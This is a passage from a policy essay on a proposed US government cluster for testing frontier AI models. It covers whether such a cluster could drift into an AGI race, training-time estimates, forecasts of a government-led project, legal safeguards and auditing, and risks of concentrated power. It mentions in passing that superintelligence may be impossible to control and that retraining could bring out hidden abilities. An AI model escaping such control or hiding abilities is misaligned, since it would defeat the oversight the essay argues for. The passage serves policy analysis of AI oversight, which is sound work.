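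If developers sent only encrypted weights, the cluster might keep most of its score of 8 under misuse, because testers could still use secret questions. Under misalignment, its score would stay closer to 3 than to 7, and renting with good white-box access could be better.

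## Whether testing and research machines stay out of the race

All of these scores hold only if officials use the cluster for testing. But the same chips can train a model, and a machine that holds several companies' frontier weights would be valuable to a government that wanted to overtake a rival. A programme that Congress funds for safety could therefore turn into a buildout of computing power for the AI race, and the rival might think it had even if it hadn't.

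### Open proposals to race

Some people openly want the government to race. The best-known proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the commission to study how trade with China affects national security. The report's top recommendation, out of 32 according to MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

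According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission wanted Congress to let officials sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI projects a DX rating, which gives a programme priority for scarce supplies. The commission gave no specific investment plan, so it's unclear how many chips it had in mind.

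Commissioner Michael Kuiken told a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", The Washington Times (2024) reported. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. The commission described the two countries as roughly even across critical technologies but judged that the United States led in AI models, so its case depends on how much harm losing that lead would do.

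The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the consequences would be so severe. Writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI would give no country a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. In his view, even a state with a huge economic and military lead couldn't safely invade such a rival. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission remains worried about Chinese AI, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control the technology from chips to model weights.

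*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a national project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every task, would involve. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, and interviewed over 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They think superintelligence could give its first owner a permanent advantage, but that the United States isn't ready to race because China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers and could copy whatever they achieve. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about China, because much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders and Harris and Harris have blacked out parts of the text.

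The project Harris and Harris propose would need a new, fully secure gigawatt-scale data centre. Many of its components would normally come from China, which could tamper with them, and moving production to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris want the project to work with intelligence agencies from the start to disrupt similar efforts abroad, and to quickly use new AI abilities for offense. They acknowledge that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and that a weapon that behaves unpredictably is useless.

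Much of this resembles the case for a secure test cluster. In both cases, the reasons for the government to start early are the threat of theft and the long time it takes to build secure sites. An official who accepts this reasoning for a test cluster could easily be persuaded to build something much bigger. At about two kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt would power 500,000 GPUs, roughly a thousand times the upper figure in the CAISI+ memo.

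### What a test machine could train

Size matters because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The time a machine needs is:

training time = operations needed ÷ (peak speed × efficiency)

TechRadar reports that Lux has a peak speed of 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion operations a second, at 8-bit precision. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this comparison assumes 40% efficiency. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

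| Machine | Time to match GPT-4's training | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GPUs like those in Lux | 2.5 years | 62 years |
| 512 GPUs like those in Lux | 228 days | 16 years |
| All of Lux, about 4,030 GPUs | 29 days | 2 years |
| Equinox, 10,000 GPUs | 12 days | 292 days |
| Solstice, 100,000 GPUs | Just over a day | 29 days |

The last two rows assume that the NVIDIA GPUs planned for Argonne are as fast as Lux's. All the times would roughly double at 16-bit precision, which developers have traditionally used for training. Better methods would shorten the times, because developers can now match GPT-4's abilities with less computing power than OpenAI used.

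Even so, a cluster of the size the memo proposes is too small to train a leading model from scratch. To match the training run of a model released in 2023, officials would have to stop all testing for most of a year. Lux is more powerful, but a run on Grok 4's scale would take it two years, and the Genesis Mission has only half of its hours. Solstice could do the same run in a month. If the government wanted to race on its own machines, it would use one like Solstice, so the main worry should be the big science machines and any testing programme that shares them.

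### What a small cluster could still do

A government that already has a frontier model's weights can retrain that model instead of training one from scratch. Retraining takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model. Retraining a model with 1.05 trillion weights on 100 billion tokens of new data would take 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which 512 GPUs could finish in about a week at the same 40% efficiency. Officials could use that week to bring out a hidden ability for a test or to make the model better at attacking foreign networks, and the number of GPUs and hours would look much the same in both cases.

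Officials could also run many copies of an existing model as research agents. The same cluster has room for 32 copies of the trillion-weight model, and each can work on several tasks at once. The agents could look for better safeguards or for better ways to train the next model. Research on training methods would contribute to a race even without a large training run.

A government test cluster wouldn't contribute much to the race while companies are already racing with far more chips for the same sort of research. The model weights on the cluster are therefore more sensitive than its chips, and limiting the cluster's size wouldn't do much to control how officials use those weights.

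### How likely a government project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the most careful estimate of whether the US government will lead a race. It describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants assumed that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States had built an AI system that made leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster, then estimated the chance that a government-led project had built it.

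A project counted only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model. Participants first made their estimates alone, then saw each other's estimates under pseudonyms. They looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final answers.

The forecasters and policy experts put the chance at 34% on average. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. As a group they were very unsure, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

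| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories under government leadership | 14% |
| One private company under contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government takes over midway | 4% |
| A company that the government legally compels | 3% |

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. A simple statistical model that treated all five groups as equally relevant gave an estimate of 59%, well above the participants' figure. Some participants thought that the threat from China might force the government to act. Others expected AI to advance too quickly for the government to respond, or pointed to tight budgets, a lack of expertise in government and a political preference for private companies.

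The group had only eleven people, and the discussion barely changed their minds. The 34% is best read as a sign that informed people take the possibility seriously. The breakdown is more useful here because it gives a government laboratory working alone only 4%. A government that decided to race would probably turn to the companies, which already have the staff and chips, so denying it a test cluster wouldn't stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act may let the President compel companies to accept contracts and direct chips to a national project, though lawyers dispute how far those powers go.

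Under the survey's definition, a safety programme could also become a government project in small steps. A law requiring companies to give the government copies of certain models wouldn't count as one by itself, nor would a presidential power to stop a dangerous training run, but the two together could. Each has a plausible safety purpose, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would already let the Energy Department demand model weights for testing. Congress should therefore look at these powers together when it considers adding a new one.

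### What a rival would see

A foreign government can't read American officials' intentions, and AI gives few outward signs of them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see military and commercial secrets. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so even a false fear that a rival is close to a decisive weapon could lead them to attack first.

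Mueller describes several ways to prevent such an attack. A government can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival, for instance by being more open. An SL-5 cluster makes reassurance harder, because the guards and isolation that keep spies out also keep out anyone who might confirm that it is only a test site.

A small testing and research site would be easier to distinguish from one that trains frontier models. At two kilowatts per GPU, 512 GPUs would draw about one megawatt, a thousandth of what a gigawatt site would draw. A rival could estimate a site's power supply from satellite images and conclude that a small one wasn't training frontier models, but it still wouldn't know which models were running there or what for.

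Experts disagree about whether a race itself would be dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't judge each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed leads companies and states to cut corners on safety, but he also wants common standards and verification. Both therefore have reason to favour a government announcing the size and purpose of its test cluster. Such an announcement would be easy to make, though a suspicious rival might not believe it.

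### How purposes drift

The Genesis Mission makes that sort of reassurance harder. Its first projects on Lux are fairly harmless, and none of those that AMD lists involves training a frontier model. But AMD announced that Lux will expand American capabilities in "science, energy and national security", and an Oak Ridge director adds economic competitiveness to that list. The original order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, and the department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). An analyst in Beijing who reads these descriptions could reasonably conclude that the United States has a national superintelligence programme, even though much of the work is on fusion plants and river levels.

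Genesis's founders described it as part of a race from the start, so it isn't a safety programme that turned into one. The problem is its broad aims, which would cover a large general-purpose model as easily as a fusion project. If Solstice opens under the same aims, a frontier model could be trained on it without changing the mission. Private AI development already has a place on the programme's first machine, Lux. Báo Mới's *Mỹ đưa siêu máy tính Lux vào hoạt động* (2026) reports that AMD's half of the machine is for developing AI technology and software.

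The government's testing body has had a less stable identity. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and had "Super Intelligence" in its name by late 2026. The name changes alone don't prove much, since its staff kept testing models. But the office had several leaders in 2026 alone, and a computing cluster may last four years or more, so one director's promise about how the office will use a cluster may not hold after that director leaves.

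Testing and research machines could drift into other uses even if everyone acts in good faith. A sensible manager will lend out GPUs that sit idle between tests, and whoever borrows them will come to rely on them. A military user with an urgent deadline and a large budget would be hard to refuse.

### Safeguards on use

A size cap is the hardest safeguard to get around quietly, because buying thousands of GPUs takes money and time. Congress could set the cap at the number of GPUs that would need a year to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. With GPUs like those in Lux at 40% efficiency, that would be about 1,600, three times the memo's upper figure. The law should state the cap in operations, since newer chips will be faster. It should also count all the computing power the testing office controls, or officials could rent GPUs beyond the cap. The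 cap could block the most demanding tests that officials might want in two years, which could need about 2,300 GPUs for a month.

A legal limit on what the machines are used for could rule out uses that a cap on their size can't. For example, Congress could bar the office from using more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to retrain any one model. That would allow the week-long retraining described above, but it is only a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. To stop officials from using many copies of a model for military work, the law would also have to list the permitted uses, such as testing, safety research and emergencies. Officials would probably interpret "emergencies" too broadly, so permission for emergency use should expire after a few weeks unless Congress renews it. A later Congress could repeal these limits, but it would have to do so in public, which would give rivals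 and voters some warning.

Reserving a share of a large machine for testing does less to keep the machine out of a race. It protects testers from being crowded out, but if they have 10% of Solstice, someone else can still train a frontier model on the other 90%. Published allocations have a similar weakness. They show that half of Lux goes to Genesis and half to AMD, but not what either uses it for. A testing office could publish more detail by reporting its GPU-hours each quarter under a few headings, including one for classified tests, and naming the largest single training run. That would reveal a large change in use without exposing any test questions.

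Who manages the machine matters more than these rules suggest. An agency that both tests models and uses them for attack has a reason to keep quiet when it finds that a new model is good at breaking into computers. The NSA, which runs the classified cyber tests under the 2026 executive order, also spies on foreign networks. Participants in the forecasting workshop thought the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project in 46% of cases. A civilian testing office with its own budget and machine would have less reason to hide a result, though it would still need the NSA's expertise.

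Outside auditors could check whether the office was obeying the rules. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes much stronger oversight for a full national AGI project, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would set up a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. Auditors would check how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Technical staff and leaders could both trigger an emergency pause, and staff would have a protected way to dissent. She also wants the leaders to be able to abandon the race if the evidence shows they can't win it safely.

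A few hundred GPUs don't justify all of those measures. But an auditor with a security clearance could compare the cluster's logs with its list of approved tests, and protected channels for complaints would cost little. Congress may also take more interest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the government's own technology. That should help in the short run, but oversight that depends on which party holds Congress is weaker than an auditor with a permanent legal right to inspect.

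### Whether government control concentrates power

Even a government with no interest in racing China could misuse a powerful model at home. Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence would concentrate power in a way existing checks and balances weren't designed for. They want something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise wants a national project to plan for "internal power grabs".

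The main reply is that private control concentrates power too. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a few executives, whom voters can't remove, decide what the most capable models may do. Hastings-Woodhouse describes private development as subject to minimal oversight. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government doesn't really know what is happening inside the companies, and that the companies try to crack down on staff they suspect of talking to it. On this view, a government that can't test models independently has to leave major decisions about public safety to people it can't hold to account.

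The reply is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of power are equally dangerous. Companies compete with each other, and customers and staff can leave them. A government has police, courts and an army, and can compel the companies. Having to ask for the best models is one of the few practical limits on a government, and putting them under its direct control would remove that limit.

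A test cluster would do this on a small scale. If five developers each sent a copy of their best model, one office would hold all five models, which no company does. The office couldn't run many copies, but a few dozen of a very capable model might be enough to search private messages for critics of the government or to attack an opponent's computers.

The office can reduce that risk by keeping each model only as long as a test requires. A contract could require it to delete the weights afterwards, with the developer present to confirm the deletion. Encrypting the weights would be safer still, because officials could use the model only for approved tests. But encryption also prevents white-box research, which is some of the most useful safety work.
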